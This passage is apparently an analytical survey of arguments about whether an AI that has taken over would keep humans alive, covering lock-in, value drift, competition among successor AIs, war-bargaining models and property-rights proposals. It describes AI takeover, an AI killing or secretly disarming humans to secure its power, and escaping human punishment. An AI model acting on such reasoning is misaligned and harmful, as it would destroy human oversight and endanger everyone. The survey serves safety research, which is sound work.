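In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long while remaining completely static. Trillions of years would require space travel and favorable physics. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for that long, but they suggest a lower bound of only 20%. They also concede that they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

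These claims are about what would be feasible, and they depend on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution. The analysis explicitly excludes the world after an AI takeover. A single AI that had taken over would already have the necessary power, and with no competitors it could use slow and wasteful methods to check its successors. But it would still have to build AIs that have the goals it intends, and its own developers' failure to do so would show that this is difficult.

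An institution could start by making itself stable for a few decades and use that time to learn how to last for centuries. Suppose it has a 5% chance of failing in its first 50 years, another 5% chance between years 50 and 500, and so on for each tenfold increase in its age. It would then have a 74% chance of lasting 5 million years. If its risk instead stayed at 5% every 50 years, it would almost certainly fail within 10,000 years.

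### What lock-in would preserve

Suppose an AI that spares humans has a 1% chance each year of making its goals permanent and, until then, a 0.1% chance each year of losing its concern for humans. The chance that its concern becomes permanent is then about 91%. If the rates are swapped, the chance is about 9%. People living under such an AI would therefore have reason to hope that it makes its goals permanent early, provided that it cares about them to begin with.

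An AI that is indifferent to humans might leave them alive because it gains nothing by killing them. If its goals were then locked in permanently, humans could never persuade it to value them for their own sake, and their survival would always depend on not interfering with its goals.

Lock-in could also trap humans in a bad arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several on the If Anyone Builds It website. An AI might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people had matured since. Or it might put digital copies of everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone. The first people to master the simulation could then rule everyone else as dictators until the stars died out.

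These arrangements would be hard to escape. To keep itself stable, a dominant institution would stop people from building a rival power, and might stop them from leaving for other parts of space. Human rulers have died, lost wars and faced coups by their own soldiers, but an AI could keep backup copies of itself and would not need human soldiers.

Lock-in doesn't have to be this rigid. Finnveden and colleagues describe arrangements that only a particular process, such as a vote, can change. An AI could permanently guarantee human survival and let humans decide everything else. But it would have to care about human freedom as well as human lives to choose that arrangement.

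### How reflection could change a small concern

Humans are the only example of general intelligence so far, and their values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking rather than stored in one place. If an AI's values are spread out in the same way, anything it learns could slightly change them. Perfect copying wouldn't prevent this, since the change would come from the AI's software working as intended.

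Goals also depend on the concepts that define them. If an AI comes to understand the world in new terms, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer have a clear meaning. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gives the example of someone from a pre-modern society who might be shocked that later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those generations stopped because they no longer believed the word "gods" referred to anything, not because they decided to be cruel.

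Habryka expects something similar to happen to the idea of respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. A much more intelligent mind might find the concepts of "agent", "preference" and even "existing" confused, and could replace them in thousands of different ways. He suspects that if he thought about his own kindness for long enough, it would no longer give special weight to the people who happened to be alive in 2022.

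The comparison with gods is imperfect, because people stopped believing in gods for lack of good evidence, whereas an AI could still see several billion humans on Earth. The AI seems more likely to revise its idea of what humans want, or of which beings count as human, than to conclude that humans don't exist. A simple desire to keep human bodies alive might therefore last longer than a desire to give people what they want.

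Another LessWrong commenter argues that caring about something complicated can lead to changing it beyond recognition. A woman might love her country's culture but dislike parts of it. If she could rewrite every detail, she would keep what she liked but change so much else that the result might horrify others who loved the original. People with enough power might do the same to dogs, making them prettier, more obedient and less messy. The commenter notes that people don't generally want to take their friends apart and improve them, but doubts that AIs would care about humans in that way.

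Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion. They imagine an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including a preference for free people getting what they want, to which it is willing to devote a billionth of the universe. They don't think this would be enough, because the AI's other preferences would affect how it understood that one. It might decide that almost every living thing counts as a person, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.

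Humans may pick up preferences this way because of peer pressure and their tribal ancestry, but Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would. Even if a young AI did, they mostly wouldn't expect the habit to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. An AI could lose the habit and still keep the stray preferences it had already acquired, but they expect those preferences to be distorted too, so they see little hope in either case.

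An AI could also stop favouring humans by widening its moral concern. A 2026 argument about "moral extension risk" starts with the reasons people give for ranking themselves above animals, such as greater intelligence, richer art and a greater capacity for happiness. Other beings could have more of each. An AI that had learned to value these traits might rank such beings above humans, just as humans rank themselves above animals. If it could create them, it might regard every year spent looking after humans instead as a serious moral loss.

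The AI could stop sparing humans without hating them, just as engineers who plan a hydroelectric dam don't add up the harm to the squirrels in the valley. Its morals might seem sound until it had to weigh humans against a being it ranked above them. It would give sensible answers if asked whether to kick a puppy or save a human, or how much to spend on a hospital, because neither question involves such a being.

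One reply to the argument is that all beings above a certain level of intelligence count equally. Humans would then be safe from beings with greater minds, but perhaps not from large numbers of beings just above the threshold, since the AI might want to create as many of those as possible. The AI would also have to decide whether two minds that merged into one had lost half their moral weight. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes that most philosophers put humans at the top, and that the usual term, "full moral status", leaves no room for anything higher. He questions this view.

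Ranking other beings above humans isn't enough to make an AI kill humans. Many people think a human matters more than a dog, but very few want to kill all the dogs so that the world can feed more humans. An AI would also have to believe that creating a better being can justify killing an existing one. Even under the 2026 argument, such killing is harder to justify than failing to create the better being. But an AI could let humans die by neglect without deciding to kill them.

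### Why kindness might last

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean a small concern for satisfying the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Humans have some of this concern for cows. They kill cows for food, but most wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would collectively give well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weaker beings. Yudkowsky and Soares, as he understands them, are confident that AIs will give less than a trillionth, which would make AIs at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

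Christiano finds it hard to justify confidence that AIs would not be kind to humans. Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a long list of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and using empathy to predict what others will do. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness look easier to produce, since other minds will have accidents of their own. AIs learn from the writings of people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for appearing kind. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. If an AI had a million preferences, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was kind.

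That calculation helps explain how a little kindness could arise, but not whether it would survive reflection. Habryka argued that it wouldn't. Christiano replied that this argument implied humans, too, would lose their kindness if they thought for long enough, so it wasn't really a claim about AIs. He doesn't believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing beings to make the best possible use of resources.

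Greenblatt agrees, and adds that agents might make trades or binding commitments before they finish reflecting. An AI that now cares about humans might arrange permanent protection for them, which could remain in force even if the AI later saw no reason for it.

Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If helping a young alien civilisation took few resources, he expects that people would teach it the meaning of friendship before they granted its wishes. He also worries that the aliens might agree to each of a series of small changes, yet end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Christiano answers that you can ask the beings you are trying to help, and try something else if they hate what you are doing.

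This answer would also help with drift, if the AI kept asking. Its idea of what humans want might change as it learned, but humans could correct it each time it made a mistake. This would fail if the AI first changed what humans wanted, which is Soares's worry. A simpler form of kindness might avoid this problem. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggests giving the weaker beings a fixed allotment of resources and then not interfering. An AI that did this wouldn't need a theory of human preferences, but people would have to cope with any dangers they created for themselves.

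The exchange moved Soares from thinking that an AI would most likely kill everyone towards thinking that it might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He put the probability of a stray concern for existing agents arising at no less than 1 in 1,000. Christiano still thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

No human has had thousands of years to think, or the ability to rewrite their own mind. An AI with both might settle on its final values quite soon after takeover. If so, the danger from reflection would be greatest in the early years, and much lower for humans still alive once the AI had finished.

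Christiano concedes one argument for expecting AIs to be less kind. Evolution shaped human values while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and had little time to remove kindness once people were intelligent enough to do without it. Developers, however, keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. He agrees that an AI will eventually stop being kind if it spends long enough in situations where kindness puts it at a serious disadvantage. The same could happen over many generations of AIs competing with one another.

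### Competition and careless copying

In September 2024, a LessWrong commenter described how competition could wear away a small concern for humans. After a takeover there might be many AIs, each building new ones. They would differ in how much they cared about humans and how good they were at seizing resources. Those that were good at seizing resources and passed this ability on would become more common. After enough generations, AIs in general would have whichever values had helped win the early competition, and those probably wouldn't include concern for humans.

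In this account, humans survive only if some of the early AIs care about them and the AIs learn to cooperate before many generations have passed. Cooperating AIs could agree to stop competing in wasteful ways, or even merge their goals. If an AI that cared about humans had enough bargaining power, the merged goals might include concern for humans. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that human governments could jointly build AIs to enforce a compromise between those governments.

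Greenblatt replies that competition need not remove such a concern. An AI can care about humans and still do whatever it takes to gain and keep power, because it can't help anyone if it loses. It would behave like a rival that wanted only power, except that it would spend a tiny amount of its resources on humans.

A critic objected that AIs that plan for the long run might not survive long enough to benefit, because short-term survival can require different behaviour. Greenblatt answered that a patient AI would see this too and secure its short-term survival first. The original commenter partly agreed, but expected the first AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent, like humans. Those AIs wouldn't reliably hide or postpone their less useful desires, so competition would act directly on what they wanted, and the danger would be greatest in the early generations.

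A slight handicap would make AIs that care about humans relatively rarer, but only very slowly. Suppose that caring about humans makes an AI's descendants grow more slowly by one part in a billion per generation. After a million generations, the ratio of caring AIs to others would still be 99.9% of its starting value. It would take about 693 million generations to fall by half.

Now suppose that competition has no effect, but each time an AI builds a successor, there is a 0.1% chance that the concern is lost. One generation of copying at that error rate does as much damage as a million generations of the slight handicap. After 1,000 generations, only 37% of the lines that began with the concern would still have it.

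| What happens in each generation | Remaining after 1,000 generations | After 1,000,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Caring AIs grow more slowly by one part in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| Copying loses the concern 0.001% of the time | 99% | 0.005% |
| Copying loses the concern 0.1% of the time | 37% | practically zero |
| Caring AIs grow more slowly by 1% | 0.004% | practically zero |

A "generation" here means a change of design, because an exact digital copy would lose almost nothing of the original's goals. Care for humans is at risk when an AI trains or designs a more capable successor and has to transfer its goals to a mind that works differently.

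If an AI checked its successors carefully and caught 99 of every 100 that had lost its concern for humans, a loss rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.001%, as in the second row. Each AI should also compare its successor with a stored copy of the original, because if each checked only that its successor resembled itself, small changes could add up to a large one over many successions without any single AI noticing.

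An AI whose concern for humans is too small to affect the competition may not bother to check that its successor shares that concern. It would first want to know that the successor shared its main goals. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution may not need successors with exactly its own values, only similar enough ones. If human survival makes up a billionth of everything an AI wants, it would consider a successor almost perfect if the only difference were indifference to humans. The AI might accept that difference in exchange for a minor improvement in speed.

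The AI might still protect its concern for humans. Testing whether a successor shares that concern might take very little effort, and an AI that copied its goals as a whole would copy the small ones too. An AI that treated human survival as a fixed rule, or reserved a share of its resources for humans, might also refuse to trade that concern for speed. Omohundro adds that an AI will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. It might therefore put off handing over to a successor, and fewer handovers would mean fewer chances to lose the concern.

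Whether a 37% chance of still caring about humans after 1,000 generations is tolerable depends on how many AIs are in charge. If one AI rules and builds one successor at a time, there is a 37% chance that the ruler will still care about humans. If there are thousands of independent AIs, about 37% of them will still care. That minority might be able to protect people, but it might not if any of the others could kill them.

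### When a race makes sparing expensive

The one in a billion handicap depends on an AI giving up very little to keep people alive. Greenblatt accepts that this could change in an all-out race. If competing AIs built industry so fast that its heat boiled the oceans, humans would need enormous shelters, and an AI willing to use only a millionth or a billionth of its resources on shelters might be unable to build any. He is fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to cooperate before that point.

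Delay is also much more serious for an AI with rivals. An AI that would gladly wait a month while people get into shelters might refuse to wait even an hour if it had a rival. Suppose two AIs are competing, and each doubles its industry every month. If one waits a month, it will be half the size of the other, and it might lose everything in the war that follows.

A delay of this kind happens only once, but other disadvantages would recur every generation, such as leaving land and sunlight to humans while rivals used theirs. If these slowed an AI's growth by 0.1% per generation, competition would erode care for humans as quickly as careless copying that lost it at the same rate. At 1%, the ratio of caring AIs to others would fall by more than 99.99% in 1,000 generations.

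Cooperation would end the competition between the AIs, but it might not preserve what was left of their concern for humans. One commenter points out that small, useless values might survive among competing AIs because nobody had removed them. AIs that cooperated well enough to redesign themselves might remove those values on purpose. That seems most likely if they regarded their concern for humans as a leftover from training. If they regarded it as one of their goals, they would have Omohundro's reason to keep it.

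A patient AI could also ignore humans until it has won, then act on its concern for them. In a race, this could be the best way to preserve that concern, since the AI would compete exactly as if it didn't have it. But unless the AI had put humans in shelters or stored scans of their brains beforehand, they might all die before the race ended.

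## Arguments from strategy: threats to the AI and promises nobody can enforce

An AI that had won such a race and still cared a little about humans might kill them to protect itself. Humans could sabotage its power stations and factories, help a competitor, or build a rival AI. The AI might accept this risk at first, because it needed people's help or had more urgent problems, and reconsider later.

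In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares treats a rival AI as the main threat to the first one. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first AI even if they couldn't. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier for the first AI than securing all its infrastructure against whatever people built next, or watching for secret projects run by clever people trying to evade the monitoring.

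### How the danger changes

The AI would probably be most vulnerable just after takeover, when it might still rely on people for repairs and run on chips they could smash. Redwood Research notes that killing most people could help an AI keep power if its control was incomplete. Sparing them could also help because the AI might need human allies, but those allies would be safe only until machines could do their work.

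As the AI's lead grew, humans would become less of a threat. In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find it easiest to win a conflict by killing most people, but he thinks a very powerful AI would have almost no such reason to kill them. By his estimate, even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend far less than a trillionth of its resources on security and still keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion. Another commenter suggests giving each person several superintelligent AI police, which could also look after that person's habitat. If those police used as much energy as all human bodies do, guarding everyone for a million years would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a tenth of a second.

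A patient AI might still object to the remaining risk. A one in a billion chance of losing everything is, on average, a loss of a billionth of everything, which is more than five times what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion for a year. If it faced that risk every year, it would have a 63% chance of losing everything within a billion years. Christiano has smaller risks in mind, and an inconvenience is much less serious than total defeat. But the AI would still have to weigh the remaining risk against the value it placed on humans. If it placed no value on them, it would remove any risk that was easy enough to remove.

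Once the AI had settled many distant stars, people with bombs could damage only one solar system. A rival AI built by humans could spread further, but it would start with one star while the first AI held billions. The danger from humans would therefore fall steeply as the AI spread, and so would its reason to kill them.

The AI could also make people harmless without killing them, by confiscating their computers, confining them to a habitat or keeping their numbers small. Concern for its security is therefore a stronger reason to expect people to lose their freedom than their lives. If the AI's control were secure, even slight care for humans could outweigh the remaining danger. An AI that spared them only because it gained nothing by killing them would have nothing to outweigh that danger, since killing them would make it slightly safer.

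Patience can make an AI less willing to guard humans forever. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Powell shows that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence every year. If an AI values next year's resources at 90% of this year's, guarding humans forever is as bad to it as using up ten years' worth of guarding resources at once. If it values them at 99.9999%, guarding forever is as bad as using up a million years' worth. But guarding humans would take so little energy that this may not matter to a powerful AI, and the chance that the guards fail is the more serious problem.

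New rivals to the AI could make humans dangerous to it again after a long calm. A person who couldn't threaten the AI alone might give a rival information or help it get past the AI's defences. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that an AI would harm humans to threaten someone else. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

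Even if Soares is right, that AI might later face rivals it had created. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so an AI could not closely supervise successors on the far side. If their goals drifted, they could become competitors, and the AI might start to worry about whom the humans would support.

A meeting with another civilisation could have the same effect. Humans might side with the newcomers, and even a little help could matter if the two powers were evenly matched. An AI that expected such a meeting might kill humans long before it happened, or spare them to make a good impression, so the prospect of aliens doesn't clearly favour either choice.

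### Why harmless people can't enforce a deal

Humans could try to reassure the AI by giving up their weapons and computers and letting it watch them. But then they would have no way to punish it for breaking a deal. If they kept enough power to enforce the deal, they would still be a threat to it.

Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a certain deal to fighting, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, and nobody could stop them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can trust the other's promise. After an AI takeover, only the AI itself could enforce a deal between it and humans.

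Fearon asks why wars happen at all, since they destroy things and both sides should therefore be able to find a deal they prefer. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war would destroy 20% of it. Fighting is then worth 40% to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. A dominant AI could probably predict the result well enough to avoid that mistake, but a commitment problem can prevent a deal even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

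Powell shows that large, rapid changes in power are especially dangerous. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing the world's resources, and each values next year's resources at 99% of this year's. Humans would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 1% chance from next year on. A war in either year would permanently destroy 20% of the resources, and the winner would keep the rest forever.

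| What happens | Total value to humans | Total value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 48 | 32 |
| They split everything equally forever | 50 | 50 |
| Humans get everything this year, then the most the AI can credibly promise | 22 | 78 |

Both sides prefer the equal split to war. But from next year, the AI could get 79.2% of the resources, on average, by fighting, so it would not settle for half. The most it could credibly promise humans is the other 20.8%. Even if humans also got everything this year, the deal would be worth only 22 years of the world's full output to them, so they would do better to fight now.

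The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this reasoning to AI. He expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power. They might also gain abilities suddenly or improve themselves. Humans might attack before the balance shifted further against them, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first. Humans might attack even if they didn't believe the AI planned to kill them because, as Fearon points out, a declining power may fight out of fear of the peace it will have to accept later.

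The thing being bargained over can also change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch, which would weaken an AI that accepted it or humans who gave it up. Even a limited right to improve itself would likewise strengthen an AI in the next negotiation. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more.

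Humans might lose their power without fighting for it. Powell discusses a model in which one side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other side does no better by fighting. In the model, war never breaks out if every concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. Humans might let an AI run their data centres, then their chip factories and then their power grid, without facing a demand that seemed worth a war.

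Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He says these models don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a fight. If the AI in the example were certain to win a war that destroyed nothing, the share it could credibly promise humans would fall from 20.8% to zero.

Humans need so few resources that even a small ability to do damage might protect them. If killing them would destroy a millionth of what the AI owned, the AI would lose less by leaving them any smaller share, and sparing them is thought to take a billionth or less. But their ability to do damage would also give the AI a good reason to disarm them, secretly if possible, and the protection would end when it succeeded.

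### When patience helps

People often keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. An AI might keep a bargain with humans for the same reason if cooperation brought it a benefit every year. Call that benefit b, and let d be the weight the AI gives to next year compared with this year. If the AI breaks the bargain now, it loses benefits worth bd next year, bd² the year after, and so on, for a total of bd/(1 − d). Keeping the bargain is therefore in the AI's interest only if the one-time gain from breaking it is no more than this total.

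| Weight given to next year, d | Largest gain the AI would forgo if humans contribute 1 a year | If they contribute 0.001 a year | If they contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 0 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | about 1,000 | 0 |

A patient AI would give up a large one-time gain to keep even a small yearly benefit from a bargain with humans. But if humans contribute nothing, there is no benefit to keep, and an AI that cares only about its own advantage would break the bargain for any gain, however patient it is.

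The benefit also has to last. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that machines replace whatever humans contribute. Even an AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present would then expect only 19 more years of benefits. It would break the bargain if it could gain more than that by breaking it.

Nor does patience help if the gain from breaking the bargain also continues. An AI that took people's land and sunlight could use them every year. The more it cared about the future, the more it would value both that use and people's cooperation. It would keep the bargain only if people contributed more each year than it could make from the resources they used. (Other AIs might also punish it for violating property rules, if they had an interest in upholding them.)

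The threat of punishment by humans could in principle give an AI a reason to spare them even if it gains little from doing so. In repeated dealings, each side can cooperate until the other cheats and then respond in kind, a strategy known as tit for tat. Fearon notes that this doesn't help the gunslingers, however long they expect to live near each other, because whoever is shot in the back can't respond. Humans couldn't respond either if the AI could kill them all at once.

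Tit for tat also requires each side to have something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans might have no obvious way to respond in kind. He suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, and publishing a list that pairs each human city with a group of the AIs' computers, which humans would attack if the AIs attacked that city. Such a threat would deter an AI only while humans could still carry it out.

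### Ways an AI might bind itself

An AI that valued keeping promises in themselves might keep a bargain even when it would gain by breaking it. Humans would first need to get a promise from it, and an AI that took power by surprise might never have made one. The AI would also have to go on valuing promises after reflecting on its values, and its successors would have to value them too. Even then, it could interpret a promise, like a rule against killing, in whatever way suited it.

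Developers could test before takeover whether an AI values keeping its word, but an AI that humans could still punish would have reason to keep its promises either way. Developers would therefore need to find the value in the AI's internal workings, which Goldstein says give relatively little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals. After takeover, only the AI and its successors could check whether it still valued keeping its word.

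An AI could instead redesign itself so that it couldn't break the bargain. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that restrict their own future choices and let the other side verify the restrictions. An agent might do this by handing its remaining decisions to a successor, or by adopting a particular rule for making decisions. It might also commit to part of a deal early and settle the rest after learning more. That would be risky for humans, because after a takeover the AI could settle the rest without them.

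Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or supervise the building of a third that both trusted. Humans would find such checks much harder. They would have to understand the redesigned AI and be sure that it hadn't hidden an unrestricted copy of itself, and that it couldn't undo the change or build a successor that lacked it.

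The AI would have a selfish reason to bind itself only while it needed something from humans. In the equal-split example, the AI expected 32 from war and would get 50 from a deal that humans could trust, so it would give up as much as 18 to make its promise believable. Once it had won, it would gain nothing by binding itself. An AI that cared about humans might still bind itself to protect them from changes in its own goals.

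Other AIs might be able to verify the restriction on humanity's behalf, if protecting humans were part of an agreement between them. But the AIs could later release each other from it without asking humans, so the protection would last only while at least one AI wanted it and was strong enough to enforce it.

A third possibility is a guardian, a separate AI built to protect humans even if the ruling AI later turned against them. Humans might build one before the takeover, or the ruling AI might build one while it still cared about them. The ruling AI would have to be unable to switch the guardian off or change its goals.

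The guardian might not need to be as powerful as the ruling AI. A ruler that wanted to kill humans only to gain the Sun would lose more than it gained by attacking if the guardian could reliably destroy two of the ruler's other stars in response. But the guardian would have to survive a surprise attack. Fearon shows that there are fewer peaceful deals both sides will keep when striking first gives a large advantage, and more when the defender has the advantage. The guardian could improve its chances of surviving by keeping copies of itself in many hidden places.

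The guardian would also have to keep up with the ruler that made it. Suppose the guardian starts with 1% of the ruler's resources, and the ruler's resources double every century while the guardian's stay the same. After 1,000 years, the guardian would have about 0.001% as much as the ruler. If the guardian's resources could grow too, it might become the powerful rival that the ruler feared humans would build. An AI that cared only slightly about humans would probably not take that risk for them.

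The guardian's goals could drift too, even with the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in*. A guardian with one narrow task might be easier to keep stable than an AI running an expanding civilisation, but it would still have to learn to recognise new kinds of attack. Humans probably couldn't check its reasoning. If they could switch it off when they thought it had gone wrong, the ruling AI could trick or force them into doing so.

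## Arguments from economics: human usefulness and a shared system of property

People would have less need for a guardian to keep an AI from harming them if the AI profited from their work, or if it couldn't take their property without putting its own at risk. Economists and legal scholars have developed both ideas, in some cases for AIs that grow powerful gradually within the human economy.

### Three ways an AI could live off human work

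In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for paperclips. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes that people cannot punish theft and considers three situations.

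In the first, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move some of their production from one area to another. The local AI can take everything, after which people will leave, or it can "skim", taking little enough that they prefer to stay. Suppose taking everything brings the AI 10 this year and 2 in each later year, while skimming brings 6 every year. Honest trade brings it only 1, so it never trades. If d is again the weight it gives to next year, skimming is at least as good as taking everything when d × (10 − 2) is at least 10 − 6, which means d is at least 0.5.

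In the second situation, one AI rules everyone and people have nowhere else to go. The payoffs can stay the same, but if the AI takes everything people have, its later income now falls because they stop producing a surplus. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson borrows this idea from Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, in which a ruler who can tax the whole economy loses revenue when it shrinks. The AI might limit its taxes to encourage production. It might also enslave people, but a patient owner would feed them and treat their illnesses if that raised their output.

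In the third case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same property. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI, and it could get 6 by ignoring people and doing something else, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at 60% or more of immediate delivery. Thompson adapts this case from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

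| Situation | What people can do | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs control other areas | Move production to a rival | Skims every year | Takes everything, then gets less because people leave |
| One AI controls everything | Nothing | Taxes every year | Takes everything, then gets less because people produce less |
| The AI has one chance to take | Produce only enough to live on | Pays in advance for more | Ignores them |

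Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But the AI cannot replace people with machines and use their land itself in any of the situations he considers.

### When human work loses its value

Thompson doesn't calculate what happens as human output becomes worthless. His conditions imply that if everything the AI could get from people falls in the same proportion, it needs the same patience as before to choose taxation over theft. For example, theft might yield 0.10 now and 0.02 a year afterwards, while taxation yields a steady 0.06 a year. This is the same choice as before on a smaller scale. Human work could therefore lose almost all its value without making theft more attractive than taxation.

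This changes if the AI has another use for the space and energy that people take up. Suppose it could remove them and earn 0.5 a year from their land. After taking everything, it would get 0.5 a year or what people still produced, whichever was more.

| Value of human output, compared with the start | Income from taxing, per year | Income from taking everything, first year | Income in each later year | Weight on next year needed for taxing to be worthwhile |
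|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 9% | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No weight is enough |

In this example, people lose their protection once the value of their work has fallen by about 92%. After that, even a patient AI would gain by taking the land, which would bring in more each year than their taxes. People could also lose their protection with no fall in their output if better technology let the AI earn more than 6 a year from the land.

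Rival AIs wouldn't help much either, because a rival has no economic reason to welcome people who produce nothing of value. People would need to find one that wanted them for some other reason. In the third situation, the AI stops paying in advance once human output is worth less than the 6 it could earn elsewhere. In Thompson's model, the AI then ignores people, who live at subsistence level, but an AI that wanted their land might not leave them alone.

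Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them in other ways, such as through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop if such a deal were cheap enough to define and enforce. Greater harm would make people more eager to pay but wouldn't give them anything the AI wanted.

### Trade protected by law

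In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They start with a situation in which humans and AIs can each seriously threaten the other. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

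Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left to punish a breach. But they could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and many small gains from such deals can add up to more than one large theft. As an illustration, if each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

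Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, saying that it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That isn't always true, because an AI that cared too little about later deals would still attack. With a thousand deals a year, though, it would only have to value next year's deals about 55% as much as this year's, so even a fairly impatient AI could prefer trade.

The argument faces a harder problem if humans stop being useful. Once an AI expects fewer than 1,667 more deals, it would gain more by attacking than by trading, and people who foresaw this might attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires trade with no predetermined end. Even then, peace depends on each side expecting the other to keep trading, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

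Humans could sell land and other resources, but only until AIs had bought what they wanted. Humans could also sell skills that machines lacked, but Salib and Goldstein expect machines to match those skills eventually. Their long-run argument relies on comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that wanted to spend all its computing power finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers.

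Whether an AI would benefit from hiring people depends on what it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could conserve them by hiring people instead. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do the work itself if it could do so more efficiently, and might seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage can also leave people with a wage too low to live on. If a machine could do a person's job using a tenth of the energy that person needs to live, an AI short of energy would pay the person at most that tenth. Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights they propose would help little once human comparative advantage ran out.

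### Why AIs might protect owners who do no work

Robin Hanson's readers attribute to him the idea that humans could retire and live on what they own after their work had become worthless. Guive Assadi develops a similar idea in *The case for AI property rights* and refers readers to Hanson's 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*. He argues that AIs would respect human property because taking it would make their own property less secure. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.

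Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of property outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would worry about being next. People who expected to lose what they earned would have less reason to work or invest.

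He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and farm produce and banned private trade. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the country was also in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who ran the farms and factories, so the collapse is weaker evidence of what would happen if AIs took property from humans who produced nothing.

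Assadi explains why AIs might still worry in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest:

1. Humans no longer do useful work and live on income from land and companies. The A, B and C AIs do all the work and have property of their own.
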